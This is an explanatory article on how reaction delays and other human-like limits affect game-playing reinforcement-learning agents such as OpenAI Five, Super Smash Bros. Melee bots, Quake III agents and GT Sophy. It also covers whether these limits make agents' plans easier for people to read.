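In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a "hero", a character with its own abilities, and spends gold on items that make the hero stronger. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base, and towers stand in their way. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Players see only the area around their own team's units and buildings. During a game of about 45 minutes, they decide when to collect gold, when to group up for a fight and which tower to attack next.

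Five copies of one neural network, trained entirely by playing against itself, controlled the agent's five heroes. Unlike AlphaStar, the network had no human games to copy, so any humanlike quality in its play could not have come from imitation. In April 2019 the agent beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. These games used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes.

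### How the delay arose

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five observed and acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. This allowed at most 450 actions a minute for each hero, though OpenAI (2018) reported an actual average of 150 to 170.

The network also acted one step late: an action chosen from one observation took effect at the next. OpenAI ran the game and the network at the same time, because pausing the game while the network chose an action would have left expensive computers idle.

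Suppose the agent receives frames 1 to 4 as a single observation. While the network processes it, the game plays frames 5 to 8, so the action takes effect on frame 9 at the earliest. The response then comes five frames (167 ms) after an enemy appears on frame 4, or eight frames (267 ms) after one appears on frame 1. The average delay is 6.5 frames, or 217 ms.

According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI chose the frame skip both to bring reactions closer to human speed and to run games faster. OpenAI added the one-step lag only to save computing power. Much of the agent's human-like delay was therefore a side effect of making the system run more efficiently.

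OpenAI's researchers compare the agent's 217 ms reaction time with the usual human figure of 250 ms, but they say people probably react more slowly than that in a Dota game. The agent's delay also didn't increase when more was happening, so it probably reacted much faster than a person in a crowded fight.

The agent could time each action more finely by outputting a number from 0 to 3 to set which of the next four frames it acted on. It never learned to use this option well, and OpenAI found that always acting on the first frame worked better. Perhaps timing an action to within 33 ms rarely helped win games, or perhaps the benefit was too small for the agent to learn from in training.

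Agents in a fighting game also made little use of fine timing. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) let agents playing Street Fighter II choose how many frames to skip after each action. They mostly chose long skips, largely regardless of what was happening in the fight, and fixed skips of similar length also worked well. This may be because agents can beat the game's built-in bots by repeating one action, which is easier to learn with long skips. OpenAI Five trained against itself, so this explanation is less likely to apply to it.

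### From 80 to 200 milliseconds

In June 2018 the agent's average reaction time was 80 ms. Greg Brockman of OpenAI explained in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) that the agent saw an event 1.5 frames late on average and could respond on the next frame, for a total delay of 2.5 frames, or about 82 ms.

In July OpenAI announced that it had raised the reaction time to 200 ms. The later figure of 6.5 frames is four more than the earlier 2.5, so the one-step lag would account for the whole change. The company said it had seen no evidence of changes in gameplay and that the agent's strength came "more from teamwork and coordination than reflexes".

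With its reactions slowed by a factor of about 2.5, OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match in August against a team that included four former professionals. This is reasonable evidence that the agent didn't depend on superhuman reflexes, because if it had, the slowdown should have caused visible trouble.

It is much weaker evidence that the delay did not hurt performance, because OpenAI published no comparison of agents that differed only in reaction time. Around the same time, the company replaced a fixed line-up of five heroes with a pool of 18 and added important parts of the game that earlier versions had left out. The August version had also been trained with about three times as much computing power as the June one, and that extra training could have hidden a loss from slower reactions.

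OpenAI could feasibly have run a small controlled test of reaction delay. Its researchers studied other settings in week-long experiments at a fraction of full scale. Four identical runs differed by about two points on their rating scale, where a two-point lead means winning roughly 58 per cent of games and an 8.3-point lead means winning 80 per cent. A few runs at each delay should therefore have been enough to detect any effect much larger than two points, at least early in training.

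Firoiu and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games with reaction delays from zero to 333 ms, and longer delays significantly lowered scores in five of them. Those games probably depend more on reflexes than Dota 2 does.

If OpenAI was right that the gameplay stayed the same, the slower reactions can't have made the agent's strategy much easier to read. But OpenAI had carried over the August agent's parameters from earlier versions, so it may have kept behavior it learned with 80 ms reactions. An agent trained with the slower reactions from the beginning might have found different strategies.

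OpenAI later trained an agent called Rerun from scratch with the reaction delay, in the final version of the environment. Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five, so training with the delay from the start did not prevent very strong play. OpenAI's researchers did not report whether Rerun's strategies were different or easier to follow.

A rule change had a more obvious effect on strategy. In the August match, each hero had its own indestructible courier, a unit that delivers items, instead of sharing a vulnerable one with the team. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the constant supply of healing items led the agent to develop its "signature high-pressure playstyle", because wounded heroes could keep attacking instead of retreating. Many observers felt they were not watching real Dota.

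### How the play looked to people

The players who lost in August 2018 still found some of the agent's reactions inhuman, even with the 200 ms delay. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, one of them, MoonMeander, recalled being about to kill an enemy hero when a courier delivered a healing item at "the frame-perfect moment" and the hero used it instantly. "No way a human could have done that," he said.

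Hand-written code controlled the couriers, so some of that timing did not come from the network. A reaction delay also slows only responses to unexpected events. If the agent can see a courier coming, it can prepare to use the item the moment it arrives.

Other complaints were about the speed of the agent's judgement. Fogged, another of the players, said that human teams stop to ask whether they are strong enough to attack, while the agent seemed to know at once. Delaying its reactions by a fifth of a second does little to change that impression. After three games, though, the players had begun to see patterns in which targets it attacked first, so they were learning to predict it even though it didn't seem human to them.

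OpenAI Five's average reaction time hardly changed between August 2018 and its 2019 match against OG, but Irpan, who watched the match, thought the reactions looked more believable than before and wondered whether OpenAI had added a delay. Something other than reaction time must have made the difference, perhaps further training or the loss of the extra couriers. Impressions like his are a poor guide to an agent's reaction time.

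Irpan also wrote that the agent "does play weird, even if it does win". For example, it often paid gold early in the game to revive dead heroes immediately, which he thought might be a good idea or just odd. Eloti Designs' *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories* reproduces a post Brockman made during the match, in which he wrote that people in test games often laughed at these revivals and then lost.

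OpenAI's researchers thought the final agent played broadly like people, with a few differences. It moved heroes around the map more often than people do, attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth it, and readily used powerful abilities that people tend to save. These are differences in judgement, which a reaction delay does not affect.

Experts sometimes could not tell who was winning. Before the first game in August 2018, the agent estimated its chance of victory at 95 per cent, though OpenAI (2018) reports that human observers thought the teams were about even. In the first game against OG, the agent announced a chance above 95 per cent, after which the commentators called the game evenly balanced, according to *The OpenAI Five*, an undated account of the match. The agent won both games. Two correct forecasts don't show that its estimates were generally accurate, but both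 differed greatly from the experts' assessments of the same positions.

People also disagreed about how far ahead the agent planned. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* said it preferred short-term strategies. OpenAI had concluded the opposite from the agent's early group attacks on towers, because heroes who join them give up gold they could have collected in the meantime.

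Some opponents found the agent predictable with enough practice. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams in the public games beat it, but according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, two of them had winning streaks of between three and ten games. OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning, so a trick that worked once could work again. A team can exploit a repeated mistake without knowing what the agent is trying to do, so these wins are better evidence of predictability than of legibility.

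### Reading plans from the agent's memory

OpenAI's researchers found the agent's aims hard to infer from its actions. Some actions were obviously useful, such as hitting an enemy who was almost dead. But when its heroes attacked a tower, the researchers could not tell whether the agent had planned to destroy it or was just doing as much damage as possible in the next few seconds.

Each hero's copy of the network had a memory, a list of 4,096 numbers that it updated at every step. To find the answer, the researchers trained small additional networks to predict later events from this memory. One predicted whether the team would win. Another predicted, for each enemy building, whether that hero would soon help destroy it. A third predicted how rich the hero would be compared with its teammates at the end of the game.

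The building predictors learned from the agent's memory without changing it, so they had no influence on how it played, while the win predictor had a very small influence on training. The main difficulty was that training used pieces of games only about 30 seconds long, and most pieces ended before the result was known. The researchers trained each predictor on the real result when a piece contained it, and otherwise on the predictor's own estimate at the end of the piece. This gradually spread information about how games ended back to earlier moments.

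For buildings, the researchers also wanted to know whether an attack was coming soon. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, give the rule for the target value y at step t:

y(t) = max(γ · y(t+1), x(t))

Here x(t) is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. At 7.5 steps a second, the target is about 0.78 when the event is 30 seconds away, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. The predictions therefore combine how likely an event is with how soon it would happen. A value of 0.39 could mean an attack that is certain to come in 113 seconds, or one with an even chance of coming in 30.

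In the first game against OG, two of the agent's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, attacked a tower at the bottom of the map, and the predictions that they would help destroy it rose. Human players then arrived and chased them away, and the predictions fell to zero. Half a minute later, creeps destroyed the tower. The predictions suggest that the agent had already given up on the attack, but someone who saw only the attack and the fallen tower might have thought the heroes' plan had worked.

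Later in the game all five heroes attacked a tower in the middle. Just before it fell, a few human players came to defend it, and most of the agent's heroes chased them a fair distance away. The predictions for those heroes dropped. A spectator could see this change of plan almost as easily by watching the chase.

The predictors were most useful before an attack began. In the same game, they predicted an attack on the middle towers, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the predictors also predicted an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. Raiman and colleagues report evidence of plans forming 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

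They also trained predictors for kills and deaths, which helped explain movements that could have more than one purpose. When a hero ran across the map, a high predicted chance of death suggested it was escaping, and a high predicted chance of a kill suggested it was hunting. The predictions could be wrong, and in one example the hero narrowly escaped after the predictor had indicated that it would die.

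It is less clear whether these results reveal intentions. The agent's memory also contains information about the state of the game, and a good forecaster could predict an attack from the heroes' positions without knowing anyone's plan. The same method predicted which buildings the enemy team would destroy, which was not part of the agent's plan. OpenAI's researchers are cautious about the bottom tower, writing that the two heroes "plan perhaps to kill it".

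Raiman and colleagues did not report comparing their predictors with the same predictors trained on the visible game alone. If the agent's memory gave better forecasts, it would probably contain something about the agent's plans that a spectator could not see. The missing comparison matters less to someone who only wants a warning of an attack, since a forecast is useful either way.

### Why slower reactions revealed so little

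The plans that the predictors detected lasted 30 to 90 seconds, or roughly 140 to 415 times the agent's average reaction time. Adding 120 ms to each reaction makes almost no difference on that scale. Spectators had plenty of time to follow the heroes across the map, but they had no way to tell which building the heroes were heading for or whether the heroes would give up if someone defended it.

Speed was probably not the main obstacle to understanding the agent's strategy in Dota 2. No one tested this directly by asking people to infer the plans of both versions, with reaction times of 80 ms and 200 ms. Nor did anyone compare the agent with human teams, whose plans may be just as hard to guess, especially when they are trying to hide them.

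Researchers could use the predictors to improve a viewer test like the one suggested for AlphaStar. They could compare viewers' guesses about the next target with the predictors' output as well as with what happened, so that they don't mark a viewer wrong for spotting a plan the agent later abandoned.

Predictors like these could also help people oversee an agent, since half a minute's warning is much more useful than an extra tenth of a second. But they require access to the network's memory, and someone has to decide beforehand which events to predict. Predictors that cover only enemy buildings would give no warning of a plan that didn't involve them.

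When people and agents played on the same team, the agents shared parts of their plans with their human teammates. Raiman and colleagues describe this as an early sign that the method could support collaboration, but they did not measure whether it helped.

### The Grok 5 challenge

A more recent proposal would restrict what the agent sees as well as how fast it reacts. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the best human team in League of Legends, another battle game for two teams of five, to a 2026 match against Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. *TLoL* (2025), a page about agents for the game, reproduces his two conditions. Grok would have to view the monitor only through a camera, seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision, and could not react or click faster than a human.

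OpenAI Five kept an advantage that the camera condition would remove. At every step, it received about 16,000 values describing the game, including details a person has to click through menus to find. Irpan suggested in 2018 that this could explain some of its teamwork, because each hero's network could infer what its teammates had just done from changes in their position, health and abilities.

The speed condition was vague because Musk gave no figures. A limit based on an average person would be much stricter than one based on the fastest professional, and a limit on the average click rate could allow superhuman bursts in a fight, as AlphaStar's first cap did. Neither condition would require Grok to make its plans clear to viewers.

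Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reported that the date, detailed conditions and opponents were still undecided. Marc Merrill, co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, replied to Musk with "Let's Discuss". Sheep Esports found that most people expected the professional team T1 to win if it played. No match appears to have taken place by early December 2026.

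## Reaction delays in Super Smash Bros., Quake III and Gran Turismo

Researchers have measured the effect of a reaction delay more directly in three games faster than Dota 2: the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, the shooter Quake III Arena and the racing simulator Gran Turismo. The loss of skill ranged from severe to too small to bring the agent down to human level. Much of the difference probably comes from how well each agent predicts the next quarter of a second.

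### Why a delay makes learning hard

Firoiu and colleagues delay an agent by d steps by holding its actions in a queue. Suppose the delay is two steps and a fighter is at position 3 on a platform with positions numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can step left, stay put or step right. If both queued actions are steps right, the fighter will be at position 5 when the action the agent chooses now takes effect, and another step right would take it over the edge. If both are steps left, it will be at position 1, where a step right is safe. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an agent that sees only the screen can't tell whether stepping right is safe.

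The agent also needs the queue of waiting actions as input. If two actions are waiting and each could be any of three options, there are 3² = 9 possible queues, so five positions become 45 situations to learn about. The Melee agents choose among 54 combinations of stick position and button, so a delay of six steps multiplies the number of situations by 54⁶, or about 25 billion.

Late observations cause the same problem as late actions. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) describes an agent that sees the world some steps late. Its situation consists of the last state it saw plus every action it has taken since, so the number of possible situations grows as fast with the delay as it does when actions are late.

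Adding the queue to the state solves the problem in theory. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) cites proofs that this turns a delayed problem into one without delay, and that the best policy for the new problem is also best for the delayed one. But an agent can't train on 25 billion versions of every situation.

Most of those versions are redundant. In the example, stepping left and then right leaves the fighter at position 3, and so does staying put twice. If the agent works out where it will be when its action takes effect, the 45 situations reduce to the five positions plus having fallen off. This shortcut is exact here because the fighter is alone. An opponent's next moves are not in the queue, so the agent has to guess them.

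A delay also makes it harder to learn which actions were good. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, gave delayed agents the last few frames and the actions taken on them. The agents were fairly strong with a delay of two or four frames, but their performance fell sharply at around six to ten. The researchers suspected that the delay hurt learning as well as play, because it puts more time between an action and its reward, and rewards in Melee were already rare.

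### Melee: forecasting the present

In Melee, a Nintendo game from 2001, two players try to knock each other off a stage. The first player to get four knockouts wins a tournament game.

The 2017 agent had no imposed delay and reacted in 33 ms. Its developers took it to two major tournaments, where it finished ahead of all ten ranked professionals whose results they list, by 65 knockouts to 36 in total. NVIDIA's *Self-Taught AI Bot Beat Professional Players at Super Smash Bros* (2017) reported that professionals who watched it found the move combinations it used most strange and "almost inhuman".

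In at least one case from the 2017 experiments, odd play came from the learning method and the weak opponent rather than from fast reactions. The experiments included two kinds of agent with the same reaction time, both trained against the game's built-in opponent. Agents trained by the actor-critic method, which learns a policy directly, attacked and counter-attacked much as people do. Agents trained by Q-learning, which learns how much reward each action will bring, consistently moved to the edge of the stage and let the opponent hit them once. The opponent then fell to its death when its second attack missed.

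In 2018 Firoiu and colleagues tested how human-like delays affect agents in Melee. They trained agents for a day against the built-in opponent at its hardest setting, with delays from zero to 250 ms. Longer delays slowed learning and greatly lowered the final rewards. They had also lowered scores in every Atari game the researchers tried except Ms. Pac-Man. Because the Melee agents trained for only a day, slower learning may explain some of the drop in their rewards.

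Their remedy copies the way the human brain seems to show us a forecast of the present. In the flash-lag effect, an optical illusion, people see a moving object slightly ahead of where it really is. Such forecasting may be how a tennis player returns a fast serve despite slow muscles and nerves.

The researchers gave their agent a separate neural network, P, that predicts the next state of the game from a state and an action. It starts from the current state and runs through the queue:

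ŝ(0) = s(t)

ŝ(i+1) = P(ŝ(i), a(t − d + i))

Here s(t) is the state the agent sees now, and a(t − d) is the oldest waiting action. After d rounds, ŝ(d) is a forecast of the state in which the agent's new action will take effect, and the agent chooses its action for that state.

The network P has three parts. One adjusts the old state a little, which suits gradual changes such as a character drifting through the air. Another predicts a new state from scratch, which suits sudden changes. The third sets the mix of the two for each feature. Training compares each forecast with the state that followed.

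Sudden changes matter a lot in Melee because each character is always in one of more than 300 "animation states", such as running, crouching or reeling from a hit. The current state determines what the character can do next. A small error in position can also turn a hit into a miss.

The researchers also changed how the agent learned from rewards. An action chosen at step t can't affect anything before step t + d, so they counted only the rewards from t + d onwards.

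Against the built-in opponent, forecasting made the agents slightly worse. That opponent is easy to exploit, and running the forecasts slows training. But when agents with a 200 ms delay trained against each other, an agent that forecast all four steps of its delay clearly beat those that forecast two or none. Partial forecasting brought little benefit.

The hardest test was against "Professor Pro", the UK's top player, ranked 41st in the world. These agents acted on every second frame, so each step of delay lasted 33 ms.

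| Delay | Steps forecast | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (200 ms) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 steps (200 ms) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 steps (233 ms) | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Acting on every second frame adds about 8 ms to each delay on average. The agent in the last row trained for three days with a delay of six steps and then for a week with a delay of seven.

Forecasting seems to have helped, even though the first agent trained for more than twice as long as the second. But 14 games is a small sample, and if the two agents at six steps had been equally good, the forecasting agent would still have taken all three wins about 15 per cent of the time. The matches between agents are stronger evidence.

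These results also give a rough idea of how much a delay weakens an agent. Without a delay, the 2017 agent beat ten ranked professionals, one of them also ranked 41st. With a delay of about 200 ms and a method designed to offset it, the 2018 agents lost more games than they won. The two projects used different training methods and faced different players, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Longer delays were impractical because at nine steps, or 300 ms, the agent couldn't compute its forecasts fast enough to play in real time.

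Firoiu and colleagues did not test their idea that human limits might lead to more relatable strategies. They measured scores, wins and losses, which show that the delayed agents were weaker but not whether they used different kinds of strategies.

### Quake III: slower shots, same flags

In Capture the Flag, a mode of Quake III Arena, two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home. Shooting an opponent "tags" them and sends them back to a starting point. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play this game from the pictures on the screen, with a new, randomly generated map for each match.

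The Quake III agents were quicker and more accurate than people at close range. They tried to tag an opponent an average of 258 ms after the opponent came into view, compared with 559 ms for people, and hit with 80 per cent of their shots, compared with 48 per cent for people. People did better at long range because they saw a sharper picture and could aim more finely. About 17 per cent of their tags were at long range, compared with 0.5 per cent of the agents' tags.

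The researchers found no significant difference in response time between good and average human players, although stronger agents tended to respond faster than weaker ones.

To see how much the agents' advantage mattered, the researchers interfered with the agents' shooting in games against a team of built-in bots. With accuracy reduced to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people did. Slowing their successful tags from an average of 233 ms to 375 ms did not change how often they won. At 448 ms, they still won 85 per cent of games.

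This test probably understates the effect of slower reactions. The interference affected only shooting, so the agents could still steer and dodge as fast as before. The bots were only moderately skilled, and even the slowest reported setting was much faster than the human average of 627 ms for a successful tag. However, the agents could not retrain for slower reactions, which would make the loss look larger.

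In a later, fairer experiment in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), agents trained from the beginning with a 267 ms delay in what they saw, which was four steps at 15 actions a second. If this delay simply adds to the earlier 258 ms, they would have tried to tag an opponent after about 525 ms, close to the human figure.

Strong human players won 21 per cent of their games against the delayed agents, and intermediate players won 12 per cent. Testers who had tried to find the agents' weaknesses won 30 per cent. In the 2018 study, two professional games testers won 25 per cent of games against agents without the delay and drew 6 per cent. Conditions may have differed between the two tests, but there is no sign in these results that the delay weakened the agents much.

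The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. Their remaining advantage was therefore in handling flags, which depends more on navigation and teamwork than on quick shots. This comparison with people doesn't show whether the delay changed the agents' style, because that would require the same counts for agents without a delay.

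The 2018 study by Jaderberg and colleagues had a better tool for this question. A program sorted two-second pieces of play into 32 groups of similar behaviour. Many groups matched an obvious behaviour, such as defending the home base, following a teammate or waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. The share of a player's pieces in each group gave a profile of how that player behaved.

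The agents' fingerprint was closest to the human one after 200,000 training games, around the time they overtook strong human players. As training continued to about 450,000 games, the agents improved further and became less like people, for example by following their teammates less. Running the same analysis on agents with and without the 267 ms delay would show fairly directly whether slower reactions change what an agent does or only how well it does it.

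People also learned to predict even agents with no added reaction delay. On one fixed map, the two professional testers studied and mapped the agents' usual routes and worked out how to avoid them. After six hours they could win consistently, but they could not when the map changed every game. They needed repetition to learn where the agents tended to go, and the agents' fast reactions did not prevent this.

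### Gran Turismo: a track that stays put

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a racing agent that beat some of the best Gran Turismo players. According to The Verge Today's *Sony ai gran turismo driving gt sophy nature paper*, GT Sophy could respond in 23 to 30 ms, while professional athletes need an estimated 200 to 250 ms. The researchers therefore trained versions with delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms. All three set faster lap times than any human.

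A racing agent can predict where its car will be after a 250 ms delay, even though a car at 250 km/h covers about 17 metres in that time. The bends are always in the same place, and the car's movement follows from its speed, its direction and the commands already queued. The agent's situation is similar to that of the lone fighter on the platform, whose future position depends only on its own queue. An opponent in Melee is harder to predict because it can do many different things in 250 ms.

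A lap time is therefore a best case for a delayed agent. Racing against other cars would be harder because the agent would have to predict drivers who may brake early or swerve to block it. A "superhuman" lap time also only has to beat human times, so the label doesn't show how much the delay slowed the agent. Lap times measure only strength, so they can't show whether the delayed agents drove differently, since two cars can post the same time while taking different lines through a corner.

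GT Sophy also had a limit separate from its reaction time: it could change its controls only 10 times a second, while a person's inputs can change up to 60 times a second. If something happened just after one of the agent's observations, the agent would not observe it until almost 100 ms later. If the 23 to 30 ms reaction time is measured from the observation, the average response to an unexpected event took closer to 75 to 80 ms.

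This limit sometimes made the agent look less human. Wurman and colleagues noted that human drivers could produce "much smoother actions" at high speed. Making an agent act less often may be fairer to human opponents, but it can also make the agent steer in steps instead of smoothly.

### Melee agents and delay research since 2025

More recent Melee bots have mostly become humanlike by copying people. In *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, Firoiu, under the username vladfi1, writes that the successor to his original bot starts by imitating recorded human games, "which makes it play a lot more like a human". He credits the imitation and doesn't mention a delay.

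Hamelink (2025), in *Transfer Learning on Character Matchups in Super Smash Bros. Melee*, also trained agents on human recordings. The agents learned to predict the player's controller inputs one frame (17 ms) ahead. Hamelink wanted to know whether agents learn better from games with one particular character or from a broader mix, so they didn't need human-like reactions. The 2026 Melee bots listed in AlphaNeural's *Behavior-cloned Super Smash Bros. Melee bots trained on human Slippi* have their reaction delay set to zero.

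These bots may still react at human speed with the delay set to zero. Just as AlphaStar learned a human pace from replays, a bot that can see enough recent frames will tend to copy the pause before a person responds to an attack. Its training doesn't push it to react faster than people unless a later stage rewards winning. The pause could then shrink, and only a fixed delay would again guarantee human speed.

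Research on delay itself has moved away from games and fairness. Much of it now deals with delays that vary, as they do for a robot on an unreliable network. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, using learned models of the environment, usually called world models. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) trains a world model to match past actions with effects that appear later.

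*Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) sorts earlier work into methods that add pending actions to the state, methods that predict the current state, and methods for delays that are random or only partly observable. It concludes that these methods mainly aim to make good decisions despite a delay. Few researchers have asked how the delay changes what happens inside an agent that uses a world model, a simpler question than whether people can follow the agent's behaviour.

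### Is an agent that predicts ahead easier to read?

A delay may well make an agent less predictable in a fight. Many Melee characters have attacks that take effect in about 125 ms, and some work almost at once. An agent that reacts in 33 ms can wait for a 125 ms attack to begin and then defend, so an observer who knows this can predict its response. An agent that reacts in 200 ms is too slow to do this and has to decide in advance whether to defend. If it always made the same choice, a good opponent would exploit it, so strong play under a delay involves some deliberate variation.

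Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum point out that human players also have to anticipate their opponents' moves, because human reactions are slow. A delayed agent that learned to vary its defence would therefore play more like a human but be harder for a spectator to predict.

A delayed agent's mistakes would also be harder to explain. If it blocks an attack that never comes, a spectator can't tell whether it predicted wrongly or had some other reason to block.

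The forecasting network could help with that, because it predicts things people understand, including each character's position, speed and animation state. A replay could show the predicted characters as faint outlines beside the real ones, so a viewer would see which attack the agent had prepared for. An agent without the network, like the one that lost all six games to Professor Pro, has to do any forecasting inside its policy, which produces nothing as easy to display.

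Such outlines would sometimes mislead, because training rewards the network for predicting the average of the possible positions. If an opponent is equally likely to jump left or right, the forecast puts it in the middle, where it almost certainly won't be. The network also treats the opponent as part of the environment, so it doesn't separately estimate what the opponent is trying to do.

The more basic limitation is that the forecast covers only about 200 ms, which is enough to explain a block or a missed punch but not a plan. The plans that OpenAI's researchers detected in their Dota 2 agent lasted at least 30 seconds. Firoiu and colleagues suggest running their network beyond the waiting actions and using it to plan, which would give a viewer more to look at. They also warn that the network's errors would quickly add up, and that an agent searching for good plans would tend to pick ones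 that exploit them.

At a delay of seven steps, the queue holds the actions the agent has already fixed for the next 233 ms. The queue is ordinary software, so a monitoring program could inspect these actions and block a dangerous one before it took effect. A person could not do this, because 233 ms is barely enough for a simple reaction. To give a human supervisor time to judge an action, the queue would have to hold several seconds of actions, and in a game like Melee the agent would have to choose them long before it could know what its opponent was going to do.

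## Game agents with human limits, judged by people and paired with them

A few researchers have measured people's reactions to agents as well as scores and wins. Some asked judges to tell an agent's movements from a person's. Others designed agents to work with human teammates, or asked observers to explain the play they were watching. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

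### Penalties for inhuman movement

According to *Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023), Fujii and colleagues proposed in 2013 to train an agent for a Mario game under "biological constraints". They used noise in the game state to mimic sensory errors, and delayed frames to mimic slow perception and movement. The other constraints covered physical fatigue and the balance people strike between repeating themselves and trying something new. Ho and colleagues note that some of these methods need internal game data, which an agent that learns only from the screen doesn't have.

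Ho and colleagues chose a narrower target: shaking and spinning, two habits that make agents in 3D games look odd. They count how often the agent switches between left and right in its last eight actions and divide by seven, the most switches possible. Each complete turn adds one more to the cost. They then subtract the cost from the reward:

r′ = r − W · σ((V − V*) ÷ h) · C

Here r is the game's reward, C measures how much the agent shakes and spins, and V is the agent's average score over its last ten games. V* is a target score, with a suggested value of 80 per cent of the best score an unpenalised agent achieves. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, W sets the largest possible penalty, and h sets how gradually the penalty comes in. The agent is therefore barely penalised for shaking and spinning while it learns the game, and the penalty grows once it plays well.

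In a game about collecting yellow bananas and avoiding blue ones, agents with this penalty scored slightly less than an unpenalised agent, but they shook much less and almost never spun. An agent trained with a constant penalty had the lowest score of any agent. It nearly stopped shaking, but by the end of training it spun about as much as the unpenalised agent. All the agents outscored the eight people who played for comparison.

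The penalty reduced performance more in a maze where the agent had to find a hidden platform, because an agent searches by turning around. Whenever the agent began to score well, the penalty rose, the agent stopped looking around and its score fell again. A spectator could have recognised the turning as a search, so here the penalty may have removed a clue to what the agent was doing.

Ho and colleagues found that an agent can drop two odd habits with little loss of score in most of these games. They measured movement and scores but didn't ask anyone to judge the play, so their results don't show whether people would then take the agent for a person.

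### Actions built from human recordings

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) used human judges in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*. Their agents controlled a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, turn a pen or move a ball. Each task came with 25 recordings of a person operating the hand.

A neural network learned to sort short pieces of these recordings into a small set of codes. The agent chooses a code, and a second network turns that code and the hand's current position into the next eight or nine actions. The agent carries out all of them before choosing another code. The method therefore limits how often the agent decides as well as which movements it can make.

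Nineteen judges watched pairs of clips, one of a person and one of an agent, and picked the one they thought was human. An agent indistinguishable from a person would fool them half the time. Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, repeated the test with 22 judges and added a version with a second, finer level of codes. Both research groups applied the codes to three standard learning methods, RLPD, IQL and SAC.

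| Agent | Task success | Judges fooled, Guo and colleagues | Judges fooled, Luqman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPD, unconstrained | 68% | 24% | 25% |
| RLPD, one level of codes | 52% | 39% | 37% |
| RLPD, two levels | 61% | – | 43% |
| IQL, unconstrained | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| IQL, one level | 39% | 32% | 32% |
| IQL, two levels | 68% | – | 38% |
| SAC, unconstrained | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| SAC, one level | 28% | 34% | 33% |
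| SAC, two levels | 32% | – | 34% |

The codes made all three kinds of agent look more human, though judges still picked the real person over the best agent 57 per cent of the time. The two panels' results match more closely than would be normal for panels this small, so it is safer not to count one as independent confirmation of the other. Luqman and colleagues also drew their clips from the best five of each agent's 25 attempts, ranked partly on human-likeness, so a typical attempt would probably fool fewer people.

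The effect on performance depended on how good the agent already was. IQL and SAC rarely succeeded on their own, and human movements gave them useful actions they hadn't learned. RLPD was already strong, and its success rate fell by 16 percentage points with one level of codes and by 7 with two. With two levels, the whole loss came from hammering, where its success rate fell from 100 to 62 per cent.

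Deciding less often doesn't seem to have caused RLPD's loss. When Guo and colleagues varied the length of the movements, RLPD succeeded 25 per cent of the time with single actions and 52 per cent with runs of nine actions. IQL with two levels of codes hammered successfully 87 per cent of the time, so human movements didn't rule out good hammering either. Some of the loss may therefore come from how RLPD learned to use the codes.

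The judges commented on how the hand moved. Unconstrained RLPD opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, and one judge complained that it "opened the door rudely". In these tasks, an agent's goal was obvious even when its movements looked strange, so the higher ratings for human-likeness don't show whether the codes made goals easier to infer.

Guo and colleagues suggest that their method could replace hand-designed delays in real-time strategy games. Testing it there with spectators would be more informative, because the goal behind a movement in these games is often unclear.

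### Partners with human delays

Agents that train together often develop habits that a new teammate doesn't share. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) try to avoid this by training an agent with simulated partners that have human limits. "Zero-shot coordination" means working with an unfamiliar teammate.

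The game is Lunar Lander, a simple task of landing a spacecraft between two flags. One player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

The simulated partners see the game 80 to 110 ms late, on average, and their commands take effect another 60 to 80 ms later. Simmons and colleagues draw the delays for each action from a bell curve with a long tail on the slow side, because people usually react at about the same speed but occasionally lapse. The partners still react somewhat faster than the 231 ms that Woods and colleagues measured for people pressing a button. After starting an action, a partner must wait about 120 to 150 ms before starting another, and it must hold each action for at least 80 ms.

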